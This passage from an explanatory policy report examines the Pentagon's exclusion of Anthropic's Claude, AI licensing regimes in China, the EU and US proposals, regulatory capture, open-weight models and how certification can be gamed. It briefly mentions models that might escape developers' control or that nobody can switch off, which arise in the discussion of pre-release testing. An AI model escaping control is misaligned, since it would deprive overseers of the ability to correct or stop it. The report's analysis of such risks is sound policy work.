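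An early analysis in Lawfare, a website about national security law, accepted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues" but found serious legal problems with Trump and Hegseth's response. That seems the best reading of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit may be right that the 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude Claude. The Pentagon had a sensible reason to stop relying on the model, but the order to contractors went much further than that reason could justify.

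It is less clear whether the two limits would have mattered in practice. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little. The two sides mainly disagreed over who has the final say on how the military uses a model.

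### How long it took to remove Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for agencies. A State Department official told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. Five others had taken interim steps. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four more.

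The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic. It had moved most of its classified work to other models by 10 September, and by early October it was telling reporters that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, military software from Palantir.

These times are a rough measure of lock-in. An agency whose staff use Claude through a website can block the website in an afternoon. A military contractor that has built Claude into its own software has to connect another model, test it and get it approved. Even the Pentagon, which already had contracts with the replacements, could switch within a year, much faster than it could replace a fighter jet or a warship.

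OpenAI gained the most in the short term, since its models reached the classified networks on the day Anthropic lost its place. Seven other companies joined in May, so this part of the market, which had depended on Claude alone, became less concentrated. The Pentagon could have achieved the same thing by adding rivals while keeping Claude, and it would have had one more supplier.

The government did not avoid Anthropic for long in other areas. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The district court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began using it, and that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies do so. This suggests that some officials will find a way to use an excluded developer's product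 when its rivals have no equivalent.

### Contractors, cloud companies and customers

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially far more damaging to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude and hold Pentagon contracts, so the order, taken literally, would have made each of them choose between Anthropic and the US military. Several law firms advised contractors that it might be best to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

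The government's lawyers did not defend this part of the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it. At a hearing in March, the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it and said that the Pentagon would "take action as needed". A contractor reading only the order had good reason to be careful. But all three cloud companies were still reselling Anthropic's models when it filed to go public later that year.

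Smaller partners were less able to wait. One company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Anthropic said in a sworn statement that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about being associated with it, but that figure doesn't show how many left. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm with ties to Donald Trump Jr., also dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

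### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in its lawsuit that the government's measures, if they all took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters reported the company as saying that the designation had already cost it billions, but the figure in the court record is a forecast.

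The forecast loss of $5bn was more alarming in March than it looks now. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $30bn, so $5bn would have been more than a sixth of Anthropic's annual revenue at that pace. By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in $5bn about every four weeks.

The government told Lin that Anthropic's growth proved it had suffered little harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because most of the growth came after the court suspended the measures. The full ban was in force for 27 days, from 27 February to 26 March. Nobody knows how much harm a ban of several months would have done, especially if the cloud companies had obeyed Hegseth's order.

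But the D.C. Circuit never suspended the exclusion from defence work, and Anthropic kept growing extremely fast while it was in force. This is the best available evidence of how much the Pentagon's business matters in this market. The loss may have hurt so little partly because Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. It spent $5bn on short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests it could easily have sold any capacity freed by lost defence customers.

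Private buyers evidently did not treat the designation as strong evidence that Claude was unreliable. They had used the product themselves, and the government's reasons were public and mostly concerned a contract. The effect could have been very different if the exclusion had been over a proven security flaw, or if the developer had been less well known and its customers had had less evidence of their own to weigh against the government's judgment.

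The government has more power over developers as a regulator than as a customer. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 affected private customers everywhere at once. The Pentagon's exclusion affected defence work, and most of its other damage came from uncertainty about what the government might do next.

### What other developers learned about setting limits

Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract, so developers that signed with the Pentagon afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form, but their terms are mostly secret. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included what the parties called a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He had reason to be harsh about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place, and outsiders cannot check his claim without seeing the blacked-out parts of OpenAI's contract.

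Staff at rival companies were less willing than their employers to accept the Pentagon's position. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in one of the 15 outside briefs filed on its side in the D.C. Circuit. Other supporters included former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Thayer wrote the only outside brief supporting the government. The number of briefs has no bearing on who is right in law, but it suggests that much of the industry saw the case as a threat to itself.

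The trade group CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic says in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Both CCIA and Anthropic have an interest in describing the ruling as broadly as possible. On a narrower reading, the Pentagon may remove a supplier whose terms restrict lawful military uses, which would still matter to any developer that sets such terms.

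The cost of setting a limit depends heavily on which measures survive in court. Take a hypothetical developer with $50bn in annual revenue, of which $1bn comes from defence work. Exclusion from defence costs it 2% of revenue. Suppose that a ban on dealing with any military contractor would cost it a further $15bn, because its cloud partners would have to leave. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that such a ban would stand, its expected loss from refusing the Pentagon is

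$1bn + 0.1 × $15bn = $2.5bn.

At a 40% chance, the expected loss is $7bn. Lin's ruling against the wider measures therefore protects a large developer's freedom to set limits more than the D.C. Circuit's ruling reduces it. But Lin's ruling gives almost no protection to a military software company that earns 80% of its revenue from defence, because the narrow exclusion alone could ruin it.

The government's arguments could also discourage some kinds of safety work. In the summer its lawyers said that Anthropic might alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. By that reasoning, the risk comes partly from a developer's beliefs and how it trains its models, and both are hard to separate from its safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous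 requests is a common safety measure, and the Pentagon had already asked OpenAI for models that refuse less often.

A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to say less in public about what its models should not do. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's most dangerous uses. Nobody has measured whether developers have become quieter. Anthropic's growth, however, shows that a developer can publicly refuse the US military without losing most of its private customers.

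The refusal probably changed little about what the military can do with AI. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that had not insisted on the same two limits, at least publicly. The law still applies to the Pentagon's use of those models, but the contract terms Anthropic wanted do not. Amodei's practical objection, that the technology was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, may be just as true of the replacements. The Pentagon's own testing now matters more, because it no longer relies on the supplier that raised the problem.

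## Would licences for AI models entrench the largest developers?

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic mostly affected defence work, but a licensing requirement would affect sales to every customer. China already has a similar requirement for public chatbots. The European Union imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models but lets them sell without prior permission. In the United States, licences for frontier models are still a proposal.

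### China's register of chatbots

China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company must file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. Tools that a company uses only internally are exempt. The procedure has four steps:

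1. The company tests its model against an official standard. The 2024 version asks for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
2. The company sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with details of its training data and content filters.
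3. Provincial officials check the file, test the model themselves and pass the application to the national regulator.
4. The national regulator adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number, which products using the service have to display.

Officials call this "filing", but it works like a licence because the company may not open the service to the public until the filing is complete. Other rules overlap with it. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists separate algorithm filings for recommendation systems and for synthetic media.

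The first group of developers, including Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, cleared the filing process at the end of August 2023. Alibaba followed about two weeks later. The register has grown quickly since. The last row below comes from a notice of new filings, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the other two follow from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

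| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The "applications" column counts products that run on another developer's filed model. Their makers only have to register with a local office, much as a medical device maker can rely on a predicate device. This makes entry easier for small software companies but leaves them dependent on the developers whose models are already on the list.

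Being cleared first doesn't seem to have protected any developer for long. Baidu's chatbot had a burst of downloads when it opened, but ByteDance's Doubao later overtook it, and DeepSeek, which wasn't in the first group, became the best-known Chinese developer in early 2025. That spring Baidu stopped charging for its chatbot. ByteDance was in the first group and kept a strong position, but it also owned some of China's most popular apps. No published study separates the effect of early clearance from such advantages, and the head start over Alibaba was only a few weeks.

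Like the American list of AI medical devices, the register counts products, not sales, so three or four companies could still have nearly all the users of its 1,245 services. The registered models are also concentrated in Beijing, which had about 30% of them in January 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

China's filing system may protect Chinese firms from foreign ones more than it protects early filers from late ones. The leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, though that is partly their own choice. Apple has got its AI service through the process, however, and added tablets and laptops to the filing in November 2026, according to a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

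China's experience shows that regulators can clear hundreds of AI services a year through a compulsory check before release, but that check mainly covers what a chatbot will say. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes longer and needs rarer expertise, so developers would probably wait much longer for a frontier model licence.

### Duties without a licence in the European Union

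The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

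A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the European Commission can add models below the line. A rough estimate of the cost of reaching the line starts from an Nvidia H100 chip, which manages perhaps 3.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in a real training run:

10²⁵ / (3.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 7.9 million chip-hours

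At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $16m. Staff, experiments and failed runs add a great deal to the cost, but a well-funded start-up can still cross the threshold. The research group Epoch AI counted over 30 models above it by mid-2025, whereas two years earlier GPT-4 was almost the only one. Because the threshold is a fixed number of calculations, it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission uses its power to raise it.

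Providers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the much smaller French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry more legal weight than the code. A company that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding duty unless they can show otherwise. Like the FDA's guidance on new types of device, a good standard saves later entrants from working out the method themselves. But small companies, unlike large ones, usually can't spare engineers to sit on standards committees for years, so a standard may describe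 what the large companies already do.

The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most providers can assess these systems themselves. An accredited body must assess AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. It must also assess some biometric systems if the maker hasn't followed a harmonised standard.

Small firms get simpler paperwork, lower assessment fees, priority access to supervised test programmes and smaller maximum fines. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is the higher of €15m and 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small firms it is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €5m therefore risks a fine of up to €150,000 instead of €15m. Smaller fines do not reduce the cost of complying, however. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a firm without a quality management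 system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up.

The standards were late, so the EU postponed the high-risk rules:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
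| August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Enforcement began only a few months ago, so it's too early to measure the Act's effect on competition among developers. The best available evidence comes from an older European law.

### What EU privacy law did to small suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising, visitor statistics and similar jobs. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites before and after that date and recorded which suppliers each site loaded for a European visitor.

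The number of suppliers per website fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and relative market concentration, measured by the HHI, rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that handle personal data and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook, and consent pop-ups didn't explain it.

The effect faded by the end of 2018, when both the number of suppliers and overall concentration were back to about their earlier levels. It lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. A plausible explanation is that websites feared fines at first and kept the suppliers that looked safest, then relaxed when few fines came. If so, concentration depended on how strictly websites expected the authorities to enforce the law, and a strictly enforced AI licence could have a longer effect.

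Johnson and colleagues measured how many websites used each supplier, not how much revenue each earned. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a larger sample. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, they followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it. Every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share.

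*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines entry and exit using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in entry is probably the more important result.

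They then built a model of the market to estimate what the missing apps would have been worth. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also removes many that would have succeeded. In the model, total app use and the benefit to consumers fall by about a third in the long run. The estimate doesn't count the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The study is also essentially a before-and-after comparison, because apps are sold worldwide and hardly any could serve as an unaffected control group.

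The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, however small, while AI licensing proposals mostly concern a handful of very large projects. The privacy studies are therefore good evidence of what would happen if a licence covered every chatbot and custom model, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if it covered only five or ten developers who already spend billions.

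### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been moving towards supporting something like a licence during 2026. In June, he compared AI models to aeroplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and called for compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, subject to protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a public agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

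The November plan goes further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements:

- A developer would assess the risks whenever it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
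- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also stop a model's training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

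Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. An agency would hold back a model that passed a threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls this combination "something close to a license to train".

If AI models need a licence, a slow agency delays every developer, and a new company with nothing else to sell suffers most. If the government only has the power to block a model, a developer could release it once the tests are done and the deadline for objections has passed. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process", but the outline doesn't settle what happens when officials don't answer.

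The supply of testers could matter just as much. Few people can judge whether a model might escape its developer's control, and embedding several in every company would occupy many of them. If testers are scarce, developers that already have a team on site will get licences first.

The waiting period takes time rather than money. The law would require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a developer finishes a model every 180 days and uses each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait takes up 8% of that period and a 90-day wait takes up half. Research would slow by less than this because staff could keep using the previous model.

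Whether the wait favours the leader depends on how "significantly greater capabilities" is defined. If it means greater than any model already in use, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up a little. If it means greater than the developer's own last model, a company that is far behind but improving quickly would wait as long as the leader, even though equally strong models were already in use elsewhere. The second definition would help to preserve the existing ranking of developers.

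Congress may not pass any of this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

### The case for an FDA for AI, and where it breaks down

The argument for approval regulation is that developers know more about their models than buyers do and have too little reason to look for problems. If an agency can refuse a product, its maker has to produce evidence before selling it, and companies with weak evidence may not apply. Buyers can then trust what is on the market, as doctors could trust FDA-tested stents. Rules that apply only after something goes wrong may come too late if the harm is a pandemic or a model that nobody can switch off.

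*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this argument. Carpenter had studied the FDA for two decades and isn't hostile to the idea of an equivalent for AI, but the paper gives four main reasons why simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI badly.

It is hard to define the product that a licence for an AI model would cover. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but a developer can change a model after release, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. If every altered version needed its own approval, the agency would face a constant backlog, and the companies with the most regulatory staff would cope best. If approval carried over to altered versions, the agency would be vouching for products it had never tested.

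The second reason is deep uncertainty about the harms. In a drug trial, researchers know roughly what they are looking for and can calculate how many patients they need to find it. For an AI model much more capable than its predecessors, nobody can put a reliable probability on the worst outcomes. Carpenter's earlier model assumes that testing steadily reduces a regulator's uncertainty. If testing doesn't do this, a cautious agency may never approve anything, or may rely on its trust in companies it knows.

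Harm from AI can also spread, since someone can copy a model or use it to attack people who never bought it. This strengthens the case for checking models before their developers apply to sell them, because a thief can steal a dangerous model first. Finally, several companies share responsibility. Different companies may train the model, adapt it, host it and sell the finished service, so it isn't obvious which of them should hold the licence.

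Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests before deciding whether to require licences. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their paper, is more favourable to licensing. It proposes requiring approval for only the largest projects, once before a big training run and again before release, but it also says that significant preparatory work has to come first. Since 2024, the dangers of AI models have become easier to demonstrate, particularly in hacking, where companies can measure what a model does. Tests for loss of control are still poor.

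### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are making for themselves (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

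This is a claim about numbers, and the earlier rule that a market has room for √(S/F) firms, given sales of S and a fixed cost of F for each, can test it. For small changes, the number of firms, N, falls by about half the percentage rise in the fixed cost:

ΔN/N ≈ −½ · ΔF/F

Suppose that a frontier developer needs 300 extra staff at $500,000 each for a licence, plus $100m of computing power for tests and $50m for outside evaluators. The total is $300m a year, which is a generous guess. If frontier models bring in $150bn a year and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10bn a year, the licence raises fixed costs by 3% and reduces the number of developers the market can support by about 1.5%. Now suppose a $2bn market for specialised models, where each firm has fixed costs of $50m.

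| Market | Compliance cost per firm | Firms before | Firms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, $150bn | $300m | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier, $150bn | $7bn | 3 | 2 |
| Specialised, $2bn | $300m | 6 | 2 |
| Specialised, $2bn | $5m | 6 | 6 |

Sacks is right about the specialised market if the full rules apply there. Whether they do depends on the threshold, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. A business that adapts an existing model with its own data would normally fall far below any threshold for training one. The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

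Compliance would have to cost about $6.7bn a year for the frontier market to lose a firm. Delaying releases might come closer to that cost than testing would. If a new model would earn an extra $10bn a year, a 60-day hold before release would cost about $1.6bn, or $3.3bn a year for a company that releases two such models annually. If rivals had to wait too, part of that revenue would be delayed rather than lost, because customers couldn't switch to a newer model elsewhere.

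The argument that training costs already exclude most entrants holds at the very top of the market. Marciniak traces the existing concentration to the cost of chips, data centres and engineers, which firms can finance internally or reserve years ahead, and licences aren't needed to explain it. The argument is weaker for companies just below the top. A developer that can raise $1bn but not $10bn might compete by training more efficiently on a smaller budget, and a $300m licensing bill would take almost a third of its money.

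High thresholds also carry a safety risk because they exempt smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially ones that people can download and customise. A capability threshold addresses this by covering dangerous models even when they are cheap and come from small companies, so the better it tracks danger, the less it works as an exemption for entrants. Legislators could pay for small developers' tests, which would remove most of the burden while still requiring the models to be tested.

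Supporters also argue that official testing can widen the market by reassuring buyers. At the frontier, sales would need to grow by only 3% to offset the $300m. Nobody has shown that AI licensing would bring this growth, and the fall in app use after the GDPR is a reason not to assume it.

The accusation of regulatory capture is partly about motives. A market leader that asks for a rule binding its rivals may be trying to burden them, or it may want to act safely but be unable to do so unless they do too. Either motive would lead Anthropic to choose 14 days for itself and ask for 60 to 90 days for everyone. Amodei also admits a tension between leading the field and slowing it down.

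Some details of the plan are evidence against regulatory capture. An industry that controls its regulator usually wants a single weak national law and protection from lawsuits. According to Parekh, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from liability. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, though the delay is a small sacrifice compared with a lasting advantage, and is good publicity.

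Critics who favour regulation object instead to large developers designing the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the right that capture is unnecessary when big business originated the rules. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Their worry is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a company will naturally propose the tests it knows how to run.

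Political capture may be the larger danger. An administration that tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and later ordered it to cut off foreign users from two models, would also have the power to halt a rival's training run or delay its approval. The plan's protections against favouritism would therefore matter more to competition than its compliance costs. The courts took six months to rule on the Pentagon's measures, and a model delayed that long could be out of date.

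### Developers who publish their models

Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the *weights* of their models, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can run the models without the developer's help. These open-weight models hold down prices, because customers can threaten to run one on their own computers, and they let small companies build products without depending on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

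A licence would be harder on open-weight developers than on other developers of the same size. An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model after a problem comes to light, so an agency would have to be much surer of the model before release. The developer also can't watch how people use the model or stop them from training away its safeguards. And it earns less from each user, since other companies can host its model and keep the revenue, so it has less income to cover the cost of testing.

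The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Amodei's June proposal has no obvious place for open release. It would require companies that develop advanced models to have strong security protecting the weights, and a developer can't both protect the weights and publish them. Taken literally, this would end open publication of models above whatever threshold the law sets. Amodei may not intend this, but the security requirement is the part of the proposals most likely to reduce competition.

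A ban on open-weight models would also remove the alternative that small firms rely on when a large developer raises its price. The firms using the models would then bear most of the loss, which the HHI for developers wouldn't measure. The safety argument for a ban is serious, since a published model that can help with a biological attack is permanently available to anyone who wants to carry one out. Legislators who accept that argument could ban the publication of only those models that fail a specific test for such a capability.

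American licences would have limited effect on Chinese models. US officials could forbid American companies to host an unlicensed model, but they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. A licence that American open-weight developers had to obtain and Chinese ones could ignore would shift the open-weight market towards China. Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine domestic regulation with strict controls on the chips and remote computing power that Chinese developers can get.

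### The lawsuit over slowing down

Developers might avoid licences by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but competition law makes that risky. Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, IAPP). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

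The subscribers argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly harm customers just as rivals who agree on prices do. They have to show an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), it isn't enough that competitors behaved in similar ways, and a chief executive who publicly says "I agree" hasn't necessarily promised to do anything. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even if they would profit from it. Much of what the four leaders said was such a request.

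The companies would be on weaker ground if they had promised one another to delay particular models, and good intentions wouldn't be a complete defence. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but official encouragement alone doesn't normally make an agreement between competitors legal.

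Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, tell developers that they may share safety test results but not release dates.

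A licence written into law avoids this problem, because each company would be obeying a statute and wouldn't need a promise from its rivals. It would also bind companies that never joined the accord, which is why Amodei says that only a law can ensure universal compliance. An accord that slows only the leaders could give the companies behind them time to catch up, while a law that slows every developer equally could keep them in their existing order.

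## Do certified developers become safer, or better at passing the test?

Certification makes AI models safer only if the work developers do to get certified also reduces the risk of harm. Some of that work usually does, but any test covers only part of what matters, and developers have to divide their engineers' limited time between what officials will check and everything else.

### Effort moves to what officials measure

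*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) sets out this problem. In one of its examples, paying teachers for their pupils' test scores encourages the teachers to neglect what the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

A simplified version for an AI developer has two kinds of safety work: t, which raises the official test score, and u, which doesn't. The cost of doing both is

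cost = ½t² + ½u² + γtu

where γ measures how much one kind of work gets in the way of the other. The certificate rewards each unit of t with w. Each unit of u earns v, perhaps because having fewer accidents protects the developer's reputation. The most profitable choice is

t = (w − γv) / (1 − γ²)

u = (v − γw) / (1 − γ²)

Raising w therefore increases t and reduces u. The table shows the result when γ = 0.5 and v = 1. In the last two columns, a unit of other safety work always adds 1 to actual safety, while a unit of test work adds either 1 or 0.25.

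| Reward for test work (w) | Test work (t) | Other safety work (u) | Total safety, good test | Total safety, poor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Even with an imperfect test, a bigger reward improves safety in this example as long as a unit of test work adds more than half as much safety as a unit of other work. In general, the cutoff is γ. If the two kinds of work help each other, γ is negative and a bigger reward always improves safety. This could happen if a developer built software to record its models' behaviour for an official test and then used it to look for other problems. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured work is important enough, the best reward for the measured work may be very small or even zero. A valuable licence that depends on a poor test could therefore be worse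 than no licence.

Some car makers have responded to a crash test by protecting the tested side of the car better than the other. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, began testing how well cars protect the driver when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating for protecting the driver. Only one protected the passenger equally well. The test was still useful, because drivers had become safer.

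### Shopping for a lenient certifier

A developer with several certifiers to choose from can also look for an easier test. Lerner and Tirole (2006) showed in *A Model of Forum Shopping* that a product's owner prefers the most sympathetic certifier whose approval will still persuade buyers.

Suppose a developer's product is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and buyers want an average of at least 70. A certifier with a pass mark of 80 would convince them, since passing products would average 90, but only 20% would pass. With a pass mark of 40, passing products would average 70, which still satisfies buyers, and 60% would pass, so the developer will choose that certifier. A less trusted developer, whose product is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 80, would need a certifier with a pass mark of 60. Stricter certifiers therefore attract the developers that buyers trust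 least.

Buyers limit the leniency in this example because they know and care how strict each certifier is. A law can remove that limit if it lets developers sell a model with a certificate from any approved body and buyers mainly need to know that the model is legal. Developers then have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier.

Developers can also apply to several certifiers and publish only the passes. The earlier test passes 90% of good products and 30% of bad ones, which left a buyer 75% confident that a product that passed was good. If a developer can apply to two certifiers that use this test and make independent errors, 99% of good products and 51% of bad ones will have a pass to publish. A buyer who hears of a pass should then be only 66% confident that the product is good, or 60% if developers can apply to three certifiers.

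### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, are the best-known case of private certifiers whose verdicts have legal force. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, but only if the ratings came from a "nationally recognized" agency. It immediately recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the same list.

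The SEC's official list of credit rating agencies protected the first agencies on it for decades. The economist Lawrence White (2010) reports in *The Credit Rating Agencies* that the SEC recognised three agencies in 1975 and only four more in the next 25 years, and that mergers had reduced the number to the original three by the end of 2000. The SEC never published clear criteria, and a new agency could hardly become nationally recognised by investors while the law gave those investors a reason to use other agencies' ratings.

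The borrowers had meanwhile started paying for the ratings, so the agencies were judging their own customers. More competition was the obvious remedy for the three agencies' dominance. Fitch, which had been much smaller than the other two, grew quickly after a series of mergers around 2000. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference to study the effect of competition in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*

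Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. This is what one would expect if the agencies were relaxing their standards to keep customers.

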